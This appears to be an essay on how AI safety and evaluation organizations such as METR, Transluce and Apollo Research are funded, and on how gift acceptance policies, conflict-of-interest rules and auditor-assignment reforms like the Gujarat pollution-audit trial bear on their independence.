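# Gift acceptance policies and funding independence for AI safety and evaluation organizations

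## Who pays for AI safety work, and what a gift acceptance policy does

A gift acceptance policy is an organization's written rules on which donations it accepts, on what conditions, and who decides. Universities, museums and charities use them to keep out gifts that are illegal, impractical or embarrassing. Organizations that test AI models or study their safety have a further reason to want one, because much of the money available to them comes from AI companies, those companies' staff and investors, or a few wealthy donors. An organization that reports on OpenAI or Anthropic is useful to the public only if its findings are sound and outsiders have good reason to believe them.

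The independence of AI evaluators became a political issue in the autumn of 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported a race to decide who would serve as outside evaluators of AI systems, and that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, then pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators the company was already working with.

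### The organizations and their money

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is an evaluator, an outside organization that tests an AI company's models or safety practices and reports what it finds. Auditing is stricter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as verifying a company's safety and security claims, and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The paper includes accounting, law and security-testing firms among the possible providers. Accenture, a consulting firm, is perhaps the nearest current example of an auditor, though Anthropic calls it an evaluator. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, is a safety research group, and Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is an advocacy group. The categories overlap a good deal. Transluce also publishes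 evaluations, and METR also researches how to measure what AI agents can do.

Assessment organizations get most of their money from philanthropy and from frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable models), according to Brundage and colleagues. The philanthropic funding is very concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the 2025 AI safety grants of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at $400 million. That is a little over 70 percent of all the giving in the digest. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives through another, but such errors would hardly change how concentrated the funding is. Most of what Coefficient has given away came from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin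 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The bulletin's 2026 forecast is $1 billion from Coefficient and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and made no AI safety grants in 2025. Donors who hold AI company shares are providing a growing proportion of the funding.

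A donation is money given without a product in return, and a grant is a donation that a foundation or government makes, usually based on a proposal. Either may be unrestricted, so that the recipient decides how to spend it, or restricted to a purpose the donor names. *Funders*, the public donor list of the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, includes both kinds from Coefficient Giving: $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, and $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers. AI companies also give restricted money. Anthropic (2026) has donated $40 million to Public First Action on the condition that none of it goes toward influencing the election of any candidate.

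Companies also buy evaluations. Apollo Research, which focuses on deceptive behavior in models, generally charges market rates, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which arrangement it used. Governments buy expertise in much the same way. In-kind support is non-monetary help, such as computing power, office space, access to unreleased models, or free tokens (the small chunks of text by which companies meter and bill model use).

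The last channel, investment, is open only to evaluators that have shares to sell. Anthropic invested in the startup Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, whose staff work inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it owns part of a firm that reports on its main competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, presents the case as a gap in the field's rules but acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

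METR's published account of its income includes nearly all of these channels. Most of the total comes from donations, the first large sum through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. METR also names individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, seven foundations (including The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation), and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that itself tests models. Other money comes from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden funds that pool gifts from several donors. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn finances. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR has taken no money from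 AI companies and refuses donations from the staff of frontier companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" that the companies supply.

Smaller gifts mostly reach METR through every.org, which passes them on in batches as unrestricted money, so a small donor cannot attach a condition. METR says in *Why donate?* that it wants many independent donors because they keep its evaluations independent and trustworthy. This reasoning holds when no donor is large, because none can then do much damage by leaving. But METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, and a budget of that size usually depends on a few big gifts. METR names its donors without giving the amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the largest supplies 5 percent of the money or 50. Transluce accepts donations that METR would turn away, but it discloses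 more about how much of its money comes from which sources. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees.

### How a gift acceptance policy works

The Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes plant-based and cultivated meat, is in a position similar to an AI evaluator's because companies with a commercial interest in its research would like to give it money. GFI's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2025) covers gifts from the first offer to a possible refund.

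GFI first checks every gift for legality, fit with its mission, effect on its programs and risk. Most ordinary gifts, such as card payments, listed shares and bequests, then go through without further review. GFI individually reviews shares in companies that do not trade on an exchange, real estate, in-kind contributions and any new gift of $25,000 or more from a first-time donor. Below that size, it investigates case by case. The threshold does not cover existing donors whose gifts grow every year, which is how an organization usually comes to depend on a donor. An evaluator copying the clause would do well to add a second trigger based on a donor's share of total income.

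Four staff members review the gifts that need it: the chief executive, the senior vice president of development, the general counsel and the vice president of operations. The written procedure gives no role to the board or to anyone outside the organization, and one of the reviewers, the senior vice president of development, is in charge of fundraising. This may be good enough for a food charity, but it seems too weak for an organization whose whole product is credible judgment.

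GFI may turn down money that comes with demands about use, timing or reporting. It may also refuse donors who expect favors in return, or who want to pay for research while having "a vested interest in a particular outcome." Applied to AI, that last clause would cover every company that pays for an evaluation of its own model.

GFI has stricter terms for companies that make or finance protein products, whether traditional or alternative. Their money may go only to open-access research and public events. They get no influence over who receives grants or what the research concludes, and GFI will not use their gifts for general operating expenses beyond reasonable overhead. Nonprofits normally prefer unrestricted money because they can decide how to spend it, and METR takes its small donations on those terms. GFI instead restricts corporate money so that its payroll never depends on these companies.

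A gift acceptance policy needs to cover two kinds of anonymous gift. Some donors are unknown to the recipient, as when money comes through a third-party platform, and GFI investigates these gifts before accepting them. Others are known to the recipient but not to the public. GFI keeps these donors' details confidential unless they consent to disclosure, although it always identifies research that a company has sponsored. Under the same rule, an evaluator could have a donor with a large stake in an AI company, and readers of its reports would be unable to find out.

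GFI publicly credits corporate sponsors on the relevant web page and in press releases, but it generally keeps their logos off research because the companies do not run or direct the research. Conference sponsors can get more, including speaking slots, provided that GFI offers the same packages to everyone.

GFI commits to declining gifts that would endanger its charitable status, damage its reputation or "generate controversy." It only reserves the right to decline money from donors who have violated human rights or whose products cause harm. It also reserves the right to return a gift at its sole discretion, but the policy doesn't set a deadline, name a decision-maker or cover money already spent, which are details an organization needs when a donor is disgraced.

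### Conflicts of interest and independence

GFI may decline a gift because of "the appearance or existence of a conflict of interest," and an apparent conflict is different from an actual one. In 2009, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. For an evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate report. Secondary interests include income, a hoped-for job and loyalty to friends. Because the definition is based on risk, saying that an evaluator has a conflict does not accuse it of bias. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* explains that a conflict exists even if nobody ever does anything wrong.

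A person's conflict of interest can be financial or simply personal. One of the lead outside investigators of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, as Curi reported. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An institution has a conflict when its own income, investments or plans depend on the party it is judging. The standard remedy for a person's conflict is recusal, which means keeping that person out of the work. Recusal doesn't help an institution, because if one AI company funds a third of the payroll, every colleague who could take over has the same conflict. Other professions limit the dependence itself. Brundage and colleagues note that auditing rules elsewhere typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies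 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They doubt AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier companies to work for.

Auditors also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. GAO, the US government's audit office, requires both. Independence in fact, which GAO calls independence of mind, means that auditors can reach a judgment free of influences that would compromise it. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt that freedom. METR applies a similar test to its own staff. According to the policy quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person unconnected with METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them.

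An evaluator's appearance of independence matters because the public cannot inspect its state of mind and must judge by its circumstances. But Bak-Coleman goes too far in concluding that independence is ultimately a matter of how outsiders see it. An evaluator can shade a report to please a company even if its finances are spotless, or be fair despite having awkward donors.

### Gifts, fees and free access

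A donor receives no product, so a gift puts only diffuse pressure on the recipient, who hopes the donor will give again, feels some gratitude, and may drift toward topics the donor likes. But one donor's money can replace another's, and an organization with several donors can manage if it loses one.

A fee pays for a particular piece of work and often comes from the company being evaluated. That company chooses its evaluator and can hire a different one next time. Apollo Research defends charging fees by arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as evaluators in established industries receive, and it refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Brundage and colleagues support banning payment that depends on the result but think the ban is insufficient, because an evaluator may still believe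 that the next contract depends on a favorable report.

A gift acceptance policy may miss free access entirely because no payment is involved. Free tokens can count as an in-kind contribution, but permission to test an unreleased model or read internal documents is hardly a gift in the usual sense. Such permission is also harder to replace than money, since only OpenAI can grant access to OpenAI's systems. The best evidence that this matters comes from METR, which takes no company money. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had affected the exercise. It let participants withdraw silently before they had approved the release of any non-public information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.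 In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in the admission shows that they were wrong, but it does show that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on its cooperation.

There are therefore two questions to examine. The first is whether funding, in any of these forms, changes what researchers and evaluators find. The second is which rules give outsiders good reason to trust the findings. These questions are separate because a rule can reassure the public without making any report more accurate, and an honest evaluator can have rules that give outsiders no good reason to trust its findings.

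## How a funder can change findings even when researchers are honest

A company that pays for an evaluation can influence the findings without offering a bribe or asking for a particular result. Its control over who gets the next contract may be enough. Economists have studied this problem mostly in auditors, who collect their fees from the firms whose accounts they check.

### The value of being hired again

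Much of this work builds on DeAngelo's argument in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation* (1981), which Simunic and Stein summarize in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986). The first audit of a client costs more than later ones because the auditor needs extra time to learn how the client works. Suppose the first audit costs the auditor $1.5 million and each later one costs $1 million. Auditors competing for the client might bid $1.2 million a year, which would lose the winner $300,000 in the first year and earn it $200,000 in each year after that. Accountants call the low opening bid low-balling. If the client leaves after one year, the auditor loses money, so the threat of leaving gives the client some power over what the auditor reports.

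Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown auditing to have a significant learning curve. The argument doesn't really need one, though, because any relationship that an evaluator would be sorry to lose creates the same pressure. Shading a report, which means making it kinder than the evidence warrants, pays when:

(chance of renewal after a favorable report − chance of renewal after a critical one) × value of the relationship > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

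Suppose an evaluator's future work for one AI company is worth $6 million, and the company renews the contract 90 percent of the time after a favorable report but 50 percent of the time after a critical one. Turning a critical report into a favorable one then gains the evaluator (0.9 − 0.5) × $6 million, or $2.4 million on average. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering this, and discovery would cost the evaluator $10 million, the expected loss is only $1 million. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of discovery exceeded 24 percent.

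Now suppose that a government office picks the evaluator by lottery and the AI company still pays the bill. Researchers tested a similar change with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the lottery, the evaluator would have the same chance of working for the company again whatever it wrote, so shading would gain it nothing and still risk $1 million. In this model, the damage comes from the company's power to choose its evaluator, and who pays hardly matters. Even if the company kept enough influence over the lottery that shading raised the evaluator's chance of being picked again by 10 percentage points, shading would gain the evaluator $600,000, which is still less than the expected loss.

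*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) discusses two other ways to take this power from a company's managers. The law could fix an auditor's term at perhaps five years, forbid the client to fire the auditor during that time, and then require the client to change firms. This proposal would also ban auditors from selling the client other services or taking jobs there, since both give auditors another reason to please the client. Alternatively, companies could buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor. The insurer wants an accurate audit because it pays for the mistakes. This works only if the insurer can estimate its losses, which would be hard for a kind of AI accident that has never happened.

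Access to unreleased models changes the calculation because it has no substitute. An evaluator that loses a $6 million contract might replace two-thirds of the income with work for other clients. The contract is then worth only $2 million more than the alternative, so the gain from shading findings is $800,000 and honesty pays better. A nonprofit that takes no money from the company might still lose $6 million in future grants if the company stopped letting it test those models. Its gain from shading is back at $2.4 million. METR's admission that its need for good relations with AI companies affected its risk report is what this version of the model would predict.

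A lottery would not solve the access problem if the winner still had to negotiate what it could see. The rule would have to guarantee a defined level of access for a fixed term, or at least require the company to explain publicly why it withdrew permission.

### Reputation as a counterforce

DeAngelo recognized that an auditor tempted to please one client has other clients to lose. Their future business works as a kind of bond, which the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. DeAngelo therefore concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent. Suppose that every client in the example is worth $6 million, that the chance of exposure is 10 percent, and that exposure drives all the other clients away. An evaluator with two clients then has an expected loss of $600,000, which is less than the $2.4 million it gains by shading its findings. With ten clients, the expected loss rises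 to $5.4 million, which is more than the gain. The loss and the gain are equal at five clients, and there are not many more frontier AI companies than that.

The future income that makes an auditor afraid of losing a client therefore also gives it a reason to audit well. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats such income as the main private safeguard of good auditing, provided that it comes from many clients. Some evidence suggests that the safeguard works. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors were stricter with their larger clients. Among companies in possible financial distress, the larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive.

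Reputation may not protect AI evaluations as well as it protects financial audits. An auditor looks bad if a client goes bankrupt soon after receiving a clean opinion, but an event that tests an AI evaluator's report may not happen for years, if at all. Reputation also protects evaluations only if the evaluator's other clients care about it. AI companies would drop an evaluator exposed as lenient if governments, insurers or customers stopped accepting its reports, but otherwise some might be happy to hire it.

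Moore and colleagues add that a firm's reputation may not restrain the people who do its work. A large audit firm can survive losing one client, but the partner in charge of that client may not get another promotion. The loss is also certain and immediate, while a lawsuit is distant and may never happen. Arthur Andersen had plenty of other clients to lose and an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards. Its leaders overruled that group on Enron, the energy company whose collapse also destroyed Andersen. Reputation is a weak restraint when exposure is unlikely, so it would be strengthened by rules that make exposure more likely, such as requiring evaluators to publish test data or let a second evaluator repeat the work.

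### Picking the most favorable report

In the repeat-business model, an evaluator knowingly biases its report, but renewal rates of 90 percent after a favorable report and 50 percent after a critical one would bias findings even if every evaluator reported what it believed. Suppose one honest evaluator is so lenient that its reports are always favorable, and another is so strict that its reports are always critical. After three renewal decisions, the lenient evaluator has a 73 percent chance of still working for the company, compared with 12.5 percent for the strict one.

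A company can get a similar result faster by consulting several evaluators at once and publishing the report it likes best. In finance this is called ratings shopping, after companies that approach several credit-rating agencies before selling a bond. Suppose three honest evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a real hazard, and their mistakes are independent. A company that hires one evaluator gets a clean report 20 percent of the time, while a company that hires all three gets at least one clean report to publish about 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

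A company can shop for a favorable evaluation only if evaluators sometimes disagree, the company can withhold reports it dislikes, and readers don't know how many it commissioned. Readers who knew there were three reports but saw only one would suspect that the other two were less favorable. A rule could therefore require companies to register every evaluation before the results are known, or give each evaluator the right to publish. An evaluator can insist on a right to publish in its own contracts, but a complete register needs the whole field to take part or a government to require it. METR let companies withdraw silently from an assessment, which similarly leaves readers with an incomplete picture.

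The same filter can work on a whole scientific literature. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this, based on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Scientists in the model compare an established treatment that succeeds 50 percent of the time with a new one that is slightly better. Policy makers start out doubting the new treatment, and a propagandist tries to keep them doubting it. The policy makers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

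In one version, the propagandist pays for sound studies of its own and publishes only those in which the better treatment happened to do badly. This is easier with small studies. If the better treatment succeeds 55 percent of the time, it will succeed with fewer than half the patients in about 26 percent of 10-patient studies, 13 percent of 100-patient studies, and under 0.1 percent of 1,000-patient studies. At the extreme, a propagandist with 1,000 patients can treat each one as a separate study and publish only the failures, of which there will be about 450.

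In the other version, the propagandist passes on unfavorable results that independent scientists have already published, without paying for any research. This was often more effective than funding studies, because a large scientific community produces many misleading results by chance. Under many of the conditions Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The propagandist did worse when policy makers consulted more scientists, when studies were larger, and when one treatment was clearly better.

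Policy makers in this model never suspect that someone has filtered the evidence, so they are easier to fool than a wary official would be. Still, the second version is a problem for any gift acceptance policy, because refusing all company money does not stop a company from quoting the evaluator's one reassuring result and ignoring the other nine. The best the evaluator can do is publish all its results in one place and correct misleading quotations.

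### Funding the researchers whose methods suit the funder

A funder can also change the findings by choosing which researchers to support before they have any results. Suppose that a hazard is real, that half the researchers use a method that detects it 80 percent of the time, and that the other half use a method that detects it 20 percent of the time. If everyone publishes equally often, 50 percent of studies report the hazard. If a company then funds the researchers who use the weaker method and they triple their output, three of every four studies come from that method, and the share that report the hazard falls to (80 + 20 + 20 + 20) ÷ 4, or 35 percent. A reader who counts studies will find nearly two to one against the hazard, even though no researcher cheated or changed their mind.

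*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this mechanism "industrial selection" and illustrates it with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients who took them lived longer, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker method, and when they organized a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. The quicker method gradually became standard, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, results from a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, doctors' use of them had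 caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's published views were the same before and after the companies began paying, so the money did not buy them. The companies cancelled their contracts with Winkle after Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, which looks more like the repeat-business mechanism. The two mechanisms are hard to separate in this history, because a researcher who sees a colleague lose funding may change their own work to avoid the same outcome.

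Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgment. Twenty researchers compare a treatment that works 50 percent of the time with one that works 45 percent of the time. Each researcher has a method that makes one treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company funds the researchers whose methods favor the inferior treatment, which lets them run more trials. Newcomers are more likely to adopt the methods of productive researchers, so their methods spread. Even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. When all the researchers used the same method, the company could not select for a favorable one, and the effect disappeared.

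Independent funding can make the problem worse. In Holman and Bruner's model, a public funder rewarded the most productive researchers. Some of them were productive only because the company had already funded them, so public money amplified the company's choice of researchers. The public funder helped once it ignored work that the company had paid for.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that a public funder could identify that work reliably, because researchers often disclose their funding poorly. They also object that the simulated company knows from the start which methods will favor it, which no real company does. In their own model, with 100 researchers, the company has to learn whom to fund from the results it sees. The company could still lead the community away from the truth, especially when methods varied widely.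 To learn well enough, though, it had to make half its decisions at random. A second funder that chose researchers at random made the company's job harder. They suggest that funders consider a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

These simulations show that a funder can skew findings even when researchers are honest, but the size of the effect depends on numbers that the modelers chose. The simulated researchers also never argue about whose method is better, as Lown's group could. Schöppl's *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* models scientists who do exchange arguments, and still finds industry influence to be a plausible threat.

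A funder can change findings through its choice of researchers even without a commercial motive. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder, so its staff's honest opinions about good methods could shape the field in this way. A single evaluator's gift acceptance policy can do little about this, because every grant may be proper. Rules for funders are more likely to help. For example, GFI's rule against corporate influence over grants stops companies from selecting researchers through GFI. AI evaluators could also test their methods on models with deliberately planted hazards and publish how many they catch. That would show whether a method catches 80 percent of the hazards or 20 percent, so a weak method could damage a researcher's reputation, as dishonesty does.

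### Choosing the question

A funder that supports only excellent methods can still decide what researchers use them to study. Scientists cannot investigate everything, so those who pay for research influence which topics get attention, as ProMarket observes. For example, the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who studied asbestos. According to Weatherall and colleagues, his work was sound and showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. This helped cigarette makers because it gave people something other than smoking to blame for the disease.

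An AI company could pay for studies of how criminals misuse its models and for none on its own security. Every study might be accurate, and the public would still learn little about the company. Schöppl modeled a related strategy, in which industry steers scientists toward experiments from which they are unlikely to learn much.

Most rules on research funding protect a study's conclusions, for example by guaranteeing the right to publish, but a funder's influence over which questions get studied comes earlier. Unrestricted gifts help because the recipient picks the topic, at least until it starts to guess what the donor would like to fund next. A pooled fund, in which several funders contribute and a body that none of them controls distributes the money, helps more because researchers don't have to guess any one funder's wishes. That body still has its own preferences, so it should probably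 publish the questions it declined to fund.

### Bias that researchers cannot see in themselves

DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. The repeat-business model is mainly about reporting, but an auditor who hopes the client is honest may also fail to discover the problem.

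Moore and colleagues think that unintentional bias is far more common than deliberate corruption. People with a stake in a conclusion, including professionals, look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly, and they usually believe they are being fair. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes experiments in which people affiliated with one side gave biased judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective, which suggests that they believed their own judgments.

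The bias may grow over time, a process Moore and colleagues call moral seduction. They imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor allows it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear violation and hoping the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are hiding it together. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that something like this happened between Andersen and Enron.

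If they are right, some popular remedies will do little. A larger fine may deter an evaluator who is considering cheating, but it has little effect on one who sincerely thinks the report is fair. Investigators who look for an incriminating email will usually find nothing, because nobody intended anything wrong. This also makes the theory hard to test in any particular case, since an unbiased auditor and an unconsciously biased one would both have a clean record. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence on whether a client's power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse, and that studies of mandatory rotation have had conflicting results. When another scholar argued for collecting more data before reforming the system, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing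 nothing was the greater risk.

The rules most likely to help either remove the evaluator's stake or change how evaluators work. Fixed terms and assigned evaluators remove much of the stake. Moore and colleagues want to change how auditors work by having them produce their own assessments instead of approving the client's, because people accept a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they make one themselves. An AI evaluator could likewise estimate a model's risks before reading the company's estimate, and decide in advance which test results would count as dangerous. It could also have its work checked by experts whom its staff respect and whose opinions they cannot easily guess, since staff who know what their reviewer wants to hear tend to find reasons for it.

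### Institutional corruption

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig describes how an organization can go wrong even when everyone in it obeys the rules. In *Institutional Corruptions*, Lessig (2013) defines institutional corruption as an influence that illegitimately makes an institution less effective, especially by weakening public trust in it. In *"Institutional Corruption" Defined*, Lessig explains that current rules may well permit such an influence, and that it counts as corruption because of its effect, such as diverting the institution from its purpose. Bribery, by contrast, is individual corruption, because a particular person breaks a duty for private gain.

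Lessig's main example is the US Congress, whose members need a small group of donors to finance their campaigns. Members hear these donors' concerns most often and govern accordingly. Lessig calls this "dependence corruption," as University of Chicago Magazine reported, and finds similar patterns in finance, the media and universities. An evaluator with one dominant funder could come to favor that funder's concerns in the same way. Its staff might choose projects that the funder tends to renew, write for the funder's staff more than for the public, and hire people the funder admires. No single decision would give a conflict-of-interest committee reason to object.

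The idea of institutional corruption depends heavily on what the institution is for. As *Theories of Institutional Corruption* explains, anyone who calls a process corrupt needs a standard for what it would look like uncorrupted. Keeping a dangerous result confidential at a company's request diverts an evaluator from its purpose if it exists to inform the public, but may be part of its job if it exists to help companies fix problems before release. An organization that does both should state which purpose takes priority when they conflict, because otherwise its gift acceptance policy has no standard to apply.

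An evaluator that loses people's trust because a rival spread a false story is not corrupt for that reason. Lessig's definition relies on the word "illegitimately" to exclude such cases, without specifying how. A cap on any one payer's share of income, like those in other auditing professions, avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to prove that a donor influenced a particular report. If the evaluator published each donor's share, outsiders could check that it keeps to the cap.

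## Experiments on paid auditors, gifts and disclosure

If audits are inaccurate because clients choose their auditors, taking that choice away should make audits more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They also had other people repeat the auditors' measurements to see which reports were false. Laboratory experiments have tested influences that are harder to isolate in the field, such as small gifts and the disclosure of a conflict of interest.

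### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

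The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

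The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the reformed system had to use an auditor assigned to it at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

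Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

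Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The reduction was 19 points after the researchers adjusted for the fact that some plants never submitted an audit.

At plants under the old system, the colleges found about 44 percent of readings over the limit, while the auditors reported about 16 percent. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, then by a rough calculation they told the regulator about only 35 percent or so of the violations. The same calculation gives about 86 percent for the reformed plants.

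The reform changed how individual audit firms reported, not only which auditors took part. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants. The regulator would therefore have learned little from a firm's reputation for honesty about whether to believe a particular report.

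Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the reformed plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in the audits, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate.

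### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. If a central pool pays a fixed fee but plants still choose their auditors, an auditor still profits from being known as lenient. Repeat measurements alone would leave the same incentive in place. Randomly assigned auditors can't afford to do the work unless the fee rises, and raising the fee without checking their readings lets them keep the extra money and invent the readings as before.

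In the trial, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay mattered. But the pay began at all of these plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after the colleges checked one of their readings there.

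In the repeat-business model, who pays hardly matters once the client can no longer choose its auditor. The trial's results fit that prediction but can't confirm it, because the plants stopped choosing their auditors and stopped paying them at the same time. The trial is therefore weak evidence for a pooled fund that leaves AI companies free to pick their evaluators.

### Applying the reform to AI evaluations

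A particle reading has an agreed unit, a standard method and a legal limit, so the colleges could show that an auditor was wrong. Some AI evaluations are nearly as easy to check, such as a score on a fixed set of tests for a fixed version of a model. Suppose an evaluator falsifies five of 50 test results, knowing that a second team will rerun ten of the 50 at random. The second team has a 69 percent chance of picking at least one false result. In the repeat-business example, honesty was more profitable once the chance of exposure exceeded 24 percent, so even this much checking would be a strong deterrent.

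However, many of the most important conclusions are judgments, such as whether a model that behaved well in tests will behave well in use. Honest experts can disagree about that, so a mismatch between two evaluators doesn't prove that either did poor work. Paying evaluators to agree with a checker would also encourage them to guess the checker's opinion. Rerunning an evaluator's tests cannot expose a hazard that the evaluator chose not to test for.

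The small number of AI companies is a lesser problem. A lottery among three qualified evaluators would still prevent a company from picking the most lenient. But each evaluator would expect to deal with the same company again, and the evaluator's staff might hope to work there. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive, as it surely is with an AI company's internal systems. They also warn that the people who check the auditors could eventually start colluding with them, which a two-year trial would probably not reveal. That danger seems greater in AI evaluation, where most of the evaluators know one another.

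I would worry more about participation, if the choice were voluntary, than about the number of companies.

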